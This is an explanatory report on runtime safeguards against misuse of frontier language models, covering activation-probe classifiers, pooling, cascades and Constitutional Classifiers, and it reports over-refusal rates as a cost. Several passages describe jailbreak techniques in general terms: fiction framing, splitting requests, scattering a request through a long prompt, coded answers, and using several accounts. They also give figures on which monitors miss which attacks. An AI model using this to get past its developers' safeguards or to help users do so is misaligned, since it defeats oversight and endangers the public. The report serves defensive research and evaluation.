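# Evaluating runtime safeguards and red-teaming against misuse of frontier language models

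## Misuse, runtime safeguards and the terms used to test them

A runtime safeguard is a system, separate from a language model's training, that checks requests or answers during use and can block them. Language models are programs that write text in reply to text. The strongest, called frontier models, can also write and run software and work through technical problems over hundreds of steps. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these models on their own computers and sell access, so every request and answer passes through systems they control. Runtime safeguards depend on that control, because anyone who downloads a model and runs it themselves can leave the safeguards out.

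These safeguards are meant to prevent misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause serious harm. Misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for, is a separate problem that developers also guard against. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of current practice, names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the two main misuse concerns. Anthropic says it has blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons (ABC News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI*, 2026).

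OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the report on capabilities, risks and safeguards released with the models in July, describes the routes to harm that OpenAI fears most. In biology and chemistry, the main worry is a novice who uses a model to help acquire or make a known agent, then releases it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI lists an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack through widely installed software, and a multi-billion-dollar break-in at international banking systems. It expects all of these to take many steps. It hypothesises that a biological attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, and serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI therefore worries less about one harmful answer than about a method that produces them reliably. Safeguards designed on this basis are too weak if a single answer can supply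 the one step a capable attacker was missing.

### Why the boundary is hard to draw

Much of the knowledge at stake is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives the example of training data on pathogens, which lets a model assist with vaccine development but could also let it help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Developers can filter such material out of the training data, but removing all of it would make the model much less useful to doctors, scientists and security staff. A model may also reach a dangerous conclusion by combining individually harmless facts. Developers therefore leave most of this knowledge in the model and have to separate legitimate requests from harmful ones.

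Anthropic published its own classification for cybersecurity when it re-released its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The classification includes the terms "exploit", which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system, and "penetration testing", which is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weak points.

| Class of request | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
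| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow it; any block is probably a mistake |

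The activities in the second row cause most of the difficulty. Security professionals do them every working day, and their requests look the same as an attacker's. According to Anthropic, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The text of a request seldom shows either.

Developers also differ on which requests they block. Anthropic aims to block searches for software flaws only where other widely available models could not find them, so what it blocks changes as competitors' models improve. OpenAI puts more weight on scale and autonomy. It lets a person use the model to look for flaws in code, but restricts long automated searches and the chaining of several exploits against live systems that belong to someone else. A "harmful" request in a developer's test results is therefore one that breaks that developer's policy, and figures from two companies may cover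 rather different kinds of requests.

Since no classifier can perfectly separate dangerous requests from acceptable ones, Anthropic adds what it calls a safety margin. It blocks some requests it would prefer to allow so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At the June launch, the company conceded in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

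### Why refusal training is not enough

The oldest safeguard is training the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Developers show it examples of good refusals and reward it for declining such requests, and afterwards it declines them without being instructed to. For several years this was the main protection against misuse.

Refusal training has weaknesses that more training does not fully fix. The Frontier Model Forum points out that it changes how a model behaves but leaves its abilities intact, so anyone who gets past the refusals can still obtain dangerous help. A model that refuses a direct request may comply when the user rephrases it, splits it into steps or puts it in a different setting. If a customer can train the model further, a few dozen harmful examples may be enough to undo the refusals. When developers train more heavily for refusal, the model starts to decline ordinary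 medical questions, a fault known as over-refusal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, refused 59% of disguised cyber requests in OpenAI's tests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI credits this large gain to new training techniques, but Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve. Newer models also do not always do better. On the most severe biology prompts in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 at 95.8%. Between those two models, the share of harmless biology prompts answered without a needless refusal rose from 91.7% to 98.9%.

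Developers therefore surround the model with further checks. They can check the prompt before the model answers, check the answer as the model writes it, review the history of the account, and reserve some kinds of help for users whose identity and purpose they have verified. This is usually called defence in depth, and its aim, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), is to "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". It works only to the extent that the layers fail on different requests. OpenAI trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that a trick that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

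### The basic terms

A *token* is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, and language models read and write one token after another. The word "unlocking" might become two tokens, "unlock" and "ing". For each token the model computes a long series of numbers, its *activations*, which depend on both the token and the text around it. The word "bank" produces different activations in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

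A *classifier* is a program that sorts inputs into classes, usually by scoring each input. An email spam filter is one example. The classifiers in runtime safeguards take either the text of a conversation or the model's activations as input. Activation classifiers take little compute to run because the model has already computed the numbers they use.

The *threshold* is the score above which a classifier flags a case. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier flags a request that scores 0.85 but not one that scores 0.6. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, so if it flags 180 out of 200 harmful requests, recall is 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, so if it flags 20 out of 10,000 harmless requests, the rate is 0.2%. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot lower either. Neither rate means much without the other,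 because a classifier that flags everything has 100% recall but also a 100% false positive rate.

A *jailbreak* is an input or method that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a user might obtain forbidden instructions by asking for them as a scene in a novel. A *universal jailbreak* works across many prohibited requests without redesign, such as an opening passage that a user can paste before any question. Sources differ on how many requests count as "many". Anthropic researchers, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), tested attacks against eight target questions. OpenAI asks for prohibited output on "multiple examples". On a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak earns the top mark for scope if it works across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack.

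*Red-teaming* is an authorised attempt to defeat a safeguard in order to find its weaknesses. For example, a developer might pay a security firm to spend a month looking for jailbreaks, and might then fix the weaknesses the firm reports.

### One request through all the layers

Suppose a user asks a model for a program that breaks into a company's payroll server through a known flaw, and says she works for the company and has permission. This request would fall into Anthropic's high-risk dual-use class, and the safeguards OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6 show how a developer could handle it.

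The model may refuse, because its training covers requests like this one. But suppose she rewords the request and the model does not refuse.

A fast classifier now checks whether the messages in the conversation concern biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A question about a pasta recipe would get no further checks. Her question does concern cybersecurity, so the system passes it to a slower and more capable model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model determines where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. A chain like this, in which a check that uses little compute comes before one that uses more, is called a cascade.

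The user may word her request so innocently that nothing in the prompt justifies blocking it. The answer is harder to disguise because it must contain a working program to be useful to her. While GPT-5.6 Sol writes, activation classifiers run on its internal numbers, and if these indicate that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text. A separate check then either confirms the harm and blocks the answer or lets the text resume.

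Checking both the prompt and the answer catches more than checking either alone. On a set of difficult biology cases, OpenAI reports recall of 87.7% for prompts, 89.7% for answers and 94.8% overall. For cybersecurity, the figures are 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. If "overall" counts cases caught by either check, the two checks miss many of the same cases, because independent failures would give combined recall of about 98.7% for biology and about 95% for cybersecurity.

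Suppose she keeps trying variations for a week. Each attempt may look minor, but the account now shows a pattern, and OpenAI can escalate it for deeper automated review and, in certain cases, human review. This is called actor-level enforcement, and its consequences range from extra monitoring and stricter blocking to suspension or a ban. OpenAI also makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. OpenAI admits that enforcement by account is a coarse tool in a dual-use field. It can also miss an attacker who spreads the work over several accounts, a weakness the Frontier Model Forum also notes in classifiers.

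If she was telling the truth, every block so far has wasted a legitimate tester's time, and the remedy is a trusted-access programme. OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the runtime safeguards that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the conditions for access, including identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key. A separate OpenAI programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, serves vetted life-science organisations.

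OpenAI compared the tiers by measuring the share of advanced cyber requests that the models completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the special model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the runtime safeguards made almost no difference on this test because GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal training was already stopping nearly everything. Judging by the example OpenAI published, the requests were plainly worded. On the disguised requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse about two in five. The comparison is loose because the two sets of requests differ, but it suggests that refusal training stops most people who ask openly and that runtime safeguards are most useful against those who disguise their requests.

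### The two questions an evaluation must answer

Evaluations can measure the time, skill, money and inside knowledge an attacker needs to get harmful help, and how much of the model's ability is left once a jailbreak works. This is more useful than asking whether a safeguard can be broken at all, since OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports over 1,700 hours of red-teaming on its system, in which no attack obtained answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's.

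The other question is how much legitimate use the safeguards block. The same system refused 0.05% of production traffic, a figure that includes justified refusals. Such an average can hide high refusal rates in particular kinds of work, since most people never ask a model about exploits or viruses. The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's safety classifiers had been triggering 42% of the time on a benchmark called FrontierBench, and that the figure fell to 5% with Claude Opus 5.

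## How an activation classifier reads a model

An activation classifier, such as those OpenAI runs while GPT-5.6 Sol writes an answer, needs very little arithmetic to score the activations for one token. Combining thousands of token scores into one verdict is harder, and the designs now in use differ mainly in how they do this.

### From one token to a score

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the list using the text that came before the token. The list at a chosen layer is the token's activation vector, h.

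The simplest activation classifier has one weight for each number in h. The weights form a second list, w, and one extra number, the bias b, shifts the result up or down. The score is

s = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight. Adding b gives the *logit*, z, which can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the logit to a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.95, and −3 becomes 0.05.

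Suppose h had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and a bias of −0.5. The products are 2.4, −0.4 and −0.3, which add up to 1.7. Adding the bias gives a logit of 1.2, which corresponds to a score of about 0.77.

Researchers call a classifier of this form a linear probe. It can work only if harmful and harmless text produce activations that differ along a single direction, given by w. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) notes that this is often roughly true for certain concepts. Where it is not, a designer can put a small neural network between h and the weights, but the classifier then has more parameters to learn.

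### Learning the weights

To fit w and b, developers gather conversations, label each one harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0), run the model over them and record the activations. A training program then adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, leaving the guarded model unchanged. The loss is −ln(s) for a harmful example, so a score of 0.77 gives a loss of 0.26 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.3. For a harmless example it is −ln(1 − s). Each adjustment adds a small multiple of (y − s)h to w, which moves the weights towards the activations of a harmful example that scored too low and away from those of a harmless example that scored too high.

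Real conversations about building biological weapons are rare, so developers mostly have language models write the examples. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons and half harmless. Models from the Claude 3.5 series wrote every prompt from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The researchers also translated prompts, put them into cipher or wrapped them in jailbreak templates, so that similar requests appeared in many forms.

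Google DeepMind relied more on people to label its training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that screen prompts to Gemini models for requests for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity specialists curated and labelled the short attack prompts, and the whole training set had only 3,175 examples. The linear probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* took their labels from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, which scored how harmful each exchange was. Yes-or-no labels worked about as well, and training on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges brought no further gain.

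The classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of training examples, which may not be what the developer intended. McKenzie and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained classifiers to detect "high-stakes" conversations, a broader category than misuse that covers any conversation that could lead to significant harm, such as a request for medical advice. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write examples, but particular words in its first attempts revealed which conversations were high-stakes. They then had it generate situations first and write queries for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed ambiguous examples and any that a simple word-counting program could classify. Even so, adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the classifier would be used improved it, which suggests that synthetic data can't fully replace real conversations.

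### Choosing the layers

Researchers have not settled on which layer to use. McKenzie and colleagues tested candidate layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on held-out data and chose layer 31 of 80. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through the model. The linear probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* use every layer, joining the activations into one very long vector with a weight for each number in it.

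Anthropic tested the choice of layers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human red-teaming, with the threshold set so that the classifier refused 0.1% of a public collection of real chats. The classifier let through about 1.4% of the attacks when it used all layers, and every smaller selection did worse. The Gemini researchers did not compare their designs with an all-layer one, so it is unclear how much those designs would gain from using every layer.

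Reading every layer complicates training because it multiplies the data to be stored by the number of layers. A team that reads only one layer can save the activations to disk and try many designs on modest machines, as the Gemini team did. For classifiers that read every layer, Anthropic found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to move them in and out of storage.

### From token scores to one verdict

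The labels described so far belong to whole prompts or exchanges, but the formula gives a score for every token. Pooling is the step that combines these scores. For example, a 1,000-token answer might contain the harmful instructions in 20 adjacent tokens that score 0.9 each, while the other 980 tokens score 0.1 each.

The mean is (20 × 0.9 + 980 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.116, barely above the score of a harmless answer. The maximum is 0.9. A sliding window averages each run of 20 tokens and keeps the highest average, which is also 0.9 because one run covers exactly the harmful passage.

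Scoring an answer by its highest token score can cause many false alarms. Suppose each token in a harmless 1,000-token answer has a 0.1% chance of a spurious high score, and that these errors are independent. The chance that no token gets a spurious high score is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the classifier raises a false alarm on about 63% of such answers. Averaging scores over a sliding window largely avoids this, because one stray score of 0.9 among nineteen of 0.1 gives an average of only 0.14.

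In practice, errors on neighbouring tokens are correlated because the tokens share most of their context. A discussion of vaccine research might raise the scores of a whole paragraph, and averaging over 20 tokens would not remove that error. The window also has to suit the length of the harmful passage. If only five tokens were harmful, the highest-scoring 20-token window would average 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 would miss them.

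An exponential moving average, which Cunningham and colleagues used, takes fewer computing resources than a sliding window. At each token, the new average is half the current score plus half the previous average, and the final score is the highest average reached. If the average starts at 0.1, one stray score of 0.9 raises it to 0.5, two in a row raise it to 0.7, and three raise it to 0.8. With a threshold of 0.65, a single stray score no longer triggers an alarm, but two in a row do. Under the same assumption of independent errors, the false alarm rate over 1,000 tokens falls from 63% to about 0.1%.

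Attention pooling uses a second list of learned numbers, the query q, to give each token a weight proportional to e^(q·h). The verdict is the weighted average of the token scores. If the learned query gives each harmful token 55 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 20 harmful tokens make up just over half of the total weight and the verdict is 0.52. The table compares the methods and includes a 100,000-token text with the same harmful passage.

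| Pooling method | 20 harmful tokens in 1,000 | 20 harmful tokens in 100,000 | One stray high score in 1,000 harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.116 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Best 20-token window | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Highest moving average | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Attention, 55 to 1 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Experiments differ on which pooling method works best, apparently because they looked for different kinds of content. McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect high-stakes conversations, and whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. They found that attention pooling did best overall, with the plain mean only slightly behind, while classifiers that used only the last token did consistently badly. Cunningham and colleagues looked for requests about biological weapons that might sit anywhere in a long prompt, and the mean was the worst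 method they tried.

Scoring each token before averaging also lets researchers display the scores as a heat map over the text, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does, and see which words raised the average.

### The Gemini designs for long inputs

A Gemini prompt can run to about a million tokens, such as when a user pastes in several codebases. In the table above, attention pooling drops from 0.52 to 0.11 as the text grows, although the harmful passage stays the same. Each ordinary token has little weight, but there are enough of them to outweigh the harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues saw this happen with an attention probe trained on short prompts, which missed most of the attacks in very long ones.

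One remedy is to train on long prompts. This worked when the team tried it, but the activations no longer fit in the training chips' memory and the cost of training rose 22-fold. The team therefore looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

All of their designs first pass each token's h through a small neural network, which gives a shorter vector y. Several "heads", ten by default, then score each y. Each head has its own learned weights, so different heads can respond to different signs of an attack. The designs differ after this step.

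*MultiMax* keeps the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up the results:

verdict = sum over heads of the maximum over tokens of (v·y)

where v is the head's own list of weights. Harmless tokens cannot dilute a maximum, however many there are. But the calculation with stray scores applies here too, and a very long prompt gives each head many more chances of a spurious high value.

The *max of rolling means attention probe* slides a ten-token window along the text, takes an attention-weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest average. Text outside a window cannot dilute that window's average, and a single odd token usually cannot determine the result. The team chose this design for its further experiments.

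Other probe designs came from an automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. The search started from an ordinary attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and early on found one very close to MultiMax. The best later design takes both the highest and the lowest value of each feature across the text and adds learned gates that strengthen or weaken features.

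The team compared designs using a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The attention probe trained on long prompts had an error rate of 2.38%. The AlphaEvolve design scored 2.53% and the rolling-means design 2.64%, both trained only on short prompts. A linear probe with mean pooling scored 6.18%. A small caveat to the AlphaEvolve figure is that the search used some long prompts to choose between designs, though no design was trained on them.

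The differences among the best designs are too small to show which is best. Each probe starts training from random values, so the team trained every design 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data. If the team repeated those 100 runs, the rolling-means and AlphaEvolve designs would each score higher about half the time. Both reliably beat the linear probes. Their advantage seems specific to cases where the inputs differ from the training data, such as by being longer. On a dozen standard classification tasks, where training and test data came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe did as well as any other design.

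### Training a classifier to judge unfinished answers

The Gemini classifiers in that paper classify prompts, which are complete before the check begins. A classifier that monitors an answer has to produce an output at every token, before the rest of the answer has been generated. This causes a problem in training because the label describes the whole exchange rather than individual tokens.

Two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory equipment. The first goes on to give dangerous instructions and has the label 1, while the second stays harmless and has the label 0. Ordinary training applies each exchange's label to all its tokens, so the shared paragraph counts once as harmful and once as harmless. The score that minimises the loss on that paragraph is 0.5, even though the paragraph is harmless.

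*Constitutional Classifiers++* deals with this by weighting the positions in an exchange unequally in the loss. A position's weight is proportional to e^(z/τ), where z is its smoothed logit and τ is a setting the researchers fixed at 1. If the opening paragraph of a harmful exchange has logits of −3 and the dangerous part has logits of 3, each dangerous position counts about 400 times as much as each opening position, so rating the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss.

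In a harmless exchange, the same rule penalises false alarms. If 190 positions have a logit of −3 and ten have a logit of 3, those ten receive about 95% of the weight. This suits a system that acts while the model is writing, because one confident mistake is enough to cut off a harmless answer. Weighting by the size of the logit regardless of sign would not work, because it would also penalise the classifier for confidently and correctly judging the opening of a harmful exchange to be harmless.

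During training, a sliding window averages the last 16 logits at each position, so an isolated spike has little effect. In use, Anthropic replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which stores one number between tokens instead of 16.

On the 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the attack success rate was highest with neither smoothing nor weighting, lower with either one, and lowest with both. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or much longer ones. Training on the highest score reached so far did worse, even though it more closely resembles how the classifier works in use. One likely reason is that the classifier then learns from only the highest-scoring token at each training step.

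With these changes, the linear probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller of two separate language-model classifiers and almost as few as the larger, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so it would block more of the users most likely to have good reasons for asking about biology or chemistry. The attackers were trying to defeat other systems, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would resist someone targeting it directly.

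### Why the computation is nearly free

An activation classifier reuses activations the guarded model has already computed, whereas a separate classifier has to process every token from scratch. *Constitutional Classifiers++* illustrates the difference with Google's open Gemma 3 models, assuming a guarded model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A linear probe on all layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

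Kramár and colleagues show that attention pooling can process a new token without recomputing anything for earlier ones, even though the new token changes each earlier token's share of the total weight. Each head keeps two running totals, the sum of the weights and the sum of the weighted scores. A new token adds one term to each, and dividing the second total by the first gives the updated score. The compute per token stays the same however long the text becomes.

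Estimates of how much compute probes save depend on what they are compared with. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes take over 10,000 times less compute to run than language models instructed to do the same job, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate about a million times less for theirs than for the models whose performance they matched. Both figures exclude the work of labelling data and training the probes.

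Activation classifiers take little compute, but they are not accurate enough to act on alone. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the best classifier from McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%. They recommend using activation classifiers at the start of a cascade, where a false alarm only triggers a second check.

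Researchers have also hoped that activations contain something the text does not, such as signs of an intention the model never writes down. One test is whether a classifier needs activations from the original run or would do as well with activations from a rerun. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions, then trained monitors to detect whether a user's hint or an instruction hidden in a document had changed the answer. Some monitors used the original run, while others used a replay in which the researchers had paraphrased the conversation, reformatted it or added a new opening instruction.

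They measured the result by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reading the original run scored higher than the best replay in every setting, but by at most 0.014. The monitors were small add-ons to the model, more complex than a linear probe, and neither task involved misuse. If the finding carries over, the main practical reason to read the original run is that it avoids running the whole model again for a replay.

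### Anthropic's 2025 comparison

A linear probe is one of several ways to reuse the guarded model's computation. Cunningham and colleagues compared several of them on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. One method keeps the whole guarded model and trains a separate copy of its final layer to output "harmful" or "not". Another, the suffix probe, appends a question asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, then applies a linear probe to the last token. The question makes the model more likely to concentrate the relevant information in one place.

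They compared these with four separate classifiers of different sizes. All of them judged only prompts. The harmful test cases were about 4,000 dangerous questions in various disguises and 2,500 prompts from earlier red-teaming. They measured performance mainly at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because a safeguard that blocks more than 10% of harmless prompts would be of little use.

| Classifier | Extra computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Detection |
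|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 0.1% (illustrative) | Worse than the smallest separate classifier |
| Linear probe, moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About level with the separate classifier that costs 25% |
| Separate classifiers, four sizes | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% | Better with size |

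Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential, so the compute figures marked as illustrative substitute for the real ones. The ranking is more informative than the exact ratios. Using the moving average instead of the mean gave a large gain for almost no extra compute, and retraining a single layer gave another. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

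The single-layer classifier fitted its training data less well than separate classifiers that did equally well on the test. The researchers take this as a sign that features taken from a large model help with unfamiliar cases, which matters for a safeguard trained mostly on synthetic prompts. They caution that the comparison may be unfair to the small separate classifiers, which would probably improve with much more training.

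The study's main caveat is that nobody tried to defeat these particular classifiers. The red-teaming prompts came from people who were attacking Claude 3.5 models and had no knowledge of the detection methods under test. The researchers warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating. Human red-teamers have since attacked the production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but that system combines a linear probe with a separate classifier, so the results do not show how the probe would do alone.

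### Why each model needs its own classifier

A classifier that reads text can guard any model, but an activation classifier's weights work with only one. The most obvious obstacle to reusing them is that activation vectors differ in length between models, so a list of 4,096 weights cannot be applied to a vector of 2,048 numbers. Models also differ in how many layers they have.

A classifier trained on one model may not work on another even if their sizes match, because training starts from random values and nothing in it makes the thousandth number in one model mean the same as the thousandth in the other. In the three-number example, h was (2, −1, 0.5) and the score was 0.77. If a second model held the same information in a different order, as (−1, 0.5, 2), the same weights would give a score of 0.06. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*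 (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested this with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, that have the same depth and the same number of activations per layer. Ordinary linear probes moved from one to the other did no better than chance.

Developers can reuse their labelled conversations when they build a classifier for a new model. They run the new model over the same texts, record its activations and fit new classifier weights. They still have to choose thresholds and test the classifier again, so a company that releases several models a year has to repeat this work regularly.

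Bakker and Louizos propose a way to reuse a classifier on another model without new labels. They pick several hundred reference texts and describe each new text by the angle between its activations and those of each reference text. These angles are comparable across models even when the raw activations are not, so a classifier trained on one model's angles can run on another. The second model needs only a single pass over the reference texts.

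The method worked only partly for safety monitoring, where the classifiers had to predict whether a separate safety model would rate an answer as unsafe. When classifiers were transferred between models in the original group of six, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one set of prompts and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which was outside that group, the figures were 0.575 and 0.669. The 0.575 is close to guessing, but it is also uncertain because the newer models gave few unsafe answers to test on. Transfer reduced recall even more than AUROC when measured at a false positive rate of 10%, which is 100 times the rate at which Anthropic tests its own classifiers.

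## How a deployed safeguard pauses, checks and blocks an answer

An activation classifier only produces a score, so a deployed system also needs rules for acting on it. The system can end the answer, hold back the text while a slower check runs, or pass the conversation to a second classifier without the user noticing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a design. The designs differ in how much they rely on the first score, which largely determines how a false alarm affects a legitimate user.

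### Anthropic's separate checks on prompts and answers

Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. The system used two language models as classifiers, both trained on synthetic examples based on a constitution. The input classifier read each prompt, and the output classifier read the answer as the model wrote it, without seeing the prompt.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The system also increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

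Some answers cannot be judged without the question. "Use the second one, but double the amount" is harmless if the user asked about cake recipes, but could be dangerous if the user asked about toxins. When Anthropic tested the system further, it found attacks that exploited the separation between the two classifiers. In some, the attacker scattered a harmful request through a long, otherwise harmless prompt, and the input classifier missed it. In others, the answer looked harmless without the prompt.

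### One classifier for the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first reads the prompt alone, as the old input classifier did. Once the model starts writing, the classifier reads the answer in batches of tokens, each time judging the answer so far together with the conversation that led to it. The system uses prompt caching to store its earlier computation, so it does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

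This makes both kinds of attack harder. A request that an attacker scatters through the prompt often becomes recognisable when the model starts putting the pieces together. A coded answer is easier to interpret alongside the prompt that set up the code.

Anthropic took an input classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5 and ran it on whole exchanges, without training it specially for this. In human red-teaming, the rate of serious successful attacks per attempt fell by more than half. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the added context, because the new classifier was also a larger model than the old output classifier. The new system cost 50% more to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

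### Anthropic's cascade and combined score

Anthropic then used a cascade to reduce the cost. In the first version, a small language model read every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which cost about three times as much to run. Many false alarms from the small model were acceptable because users would notice one only if the larger classifier made the same mistake.

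The final version, which Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a linear probe in place of the small language model. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. While its score stays below a threshold, the answer continues and no other classifier runs. Once the score passes the threshold, the Haiku 4.5 classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

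Suppose, for illustration, that the system blocks any exchange with a combined logit above 0. If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the second classifier gives −4, the combined logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the answer continues. If the classifier gives −1 instead, the combined logit is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, and the system blocks the answer even though the classifier rated it as probably harmless. The classifier can prevent a block only if its logit is negative enough to outweigh the probe's.

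Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, their scores were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, and the combination let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the weights in this experiment using the same exchanges on which they reported the result, which tends to inflate results. The inflation is probably small here, since equal weights did almost as well as the best ones.

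The table gives the cost of each system relative to the separate input and output classifiers, which Anthropic rebuilt for the comparison.

| System | Share of traffic that reaches a second stage | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | No second stage | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | No second stage | 150 |
| Small language model, then larger classifier | About 10% | 27.8 |
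| Linear probe, then combined score | About 5.5% | 3.5 |

Anthropic describes the final system as using about 40 times less compute, but this is relative to the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive system in the table. Relative to the separate classifiers, it uses about 29 times less. The cascade accounts for only part of the saving, since the updated Haiku 4.5 classifier, even when run on everything, used only a third as much compute as the original exchange classifier. Anthropic puts the final overhead at roughly 1% of the compute used to serve Claude Opus 4.

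A single flag from the final system blocks the rest of the answer, so the user sees a reply that stops partway. If only the probe flags an answer by mistake, the answer continues with a little extra computation, but a mistaken flag from the combined score cuts off a legitimate user's answer.

A correct flag can also come too late, because the probe's score is a moving average and some harmful text may reach the user before the score is high enough to trigger a flag. In the tests on the 7,000 exchanges, the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point in the answer. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

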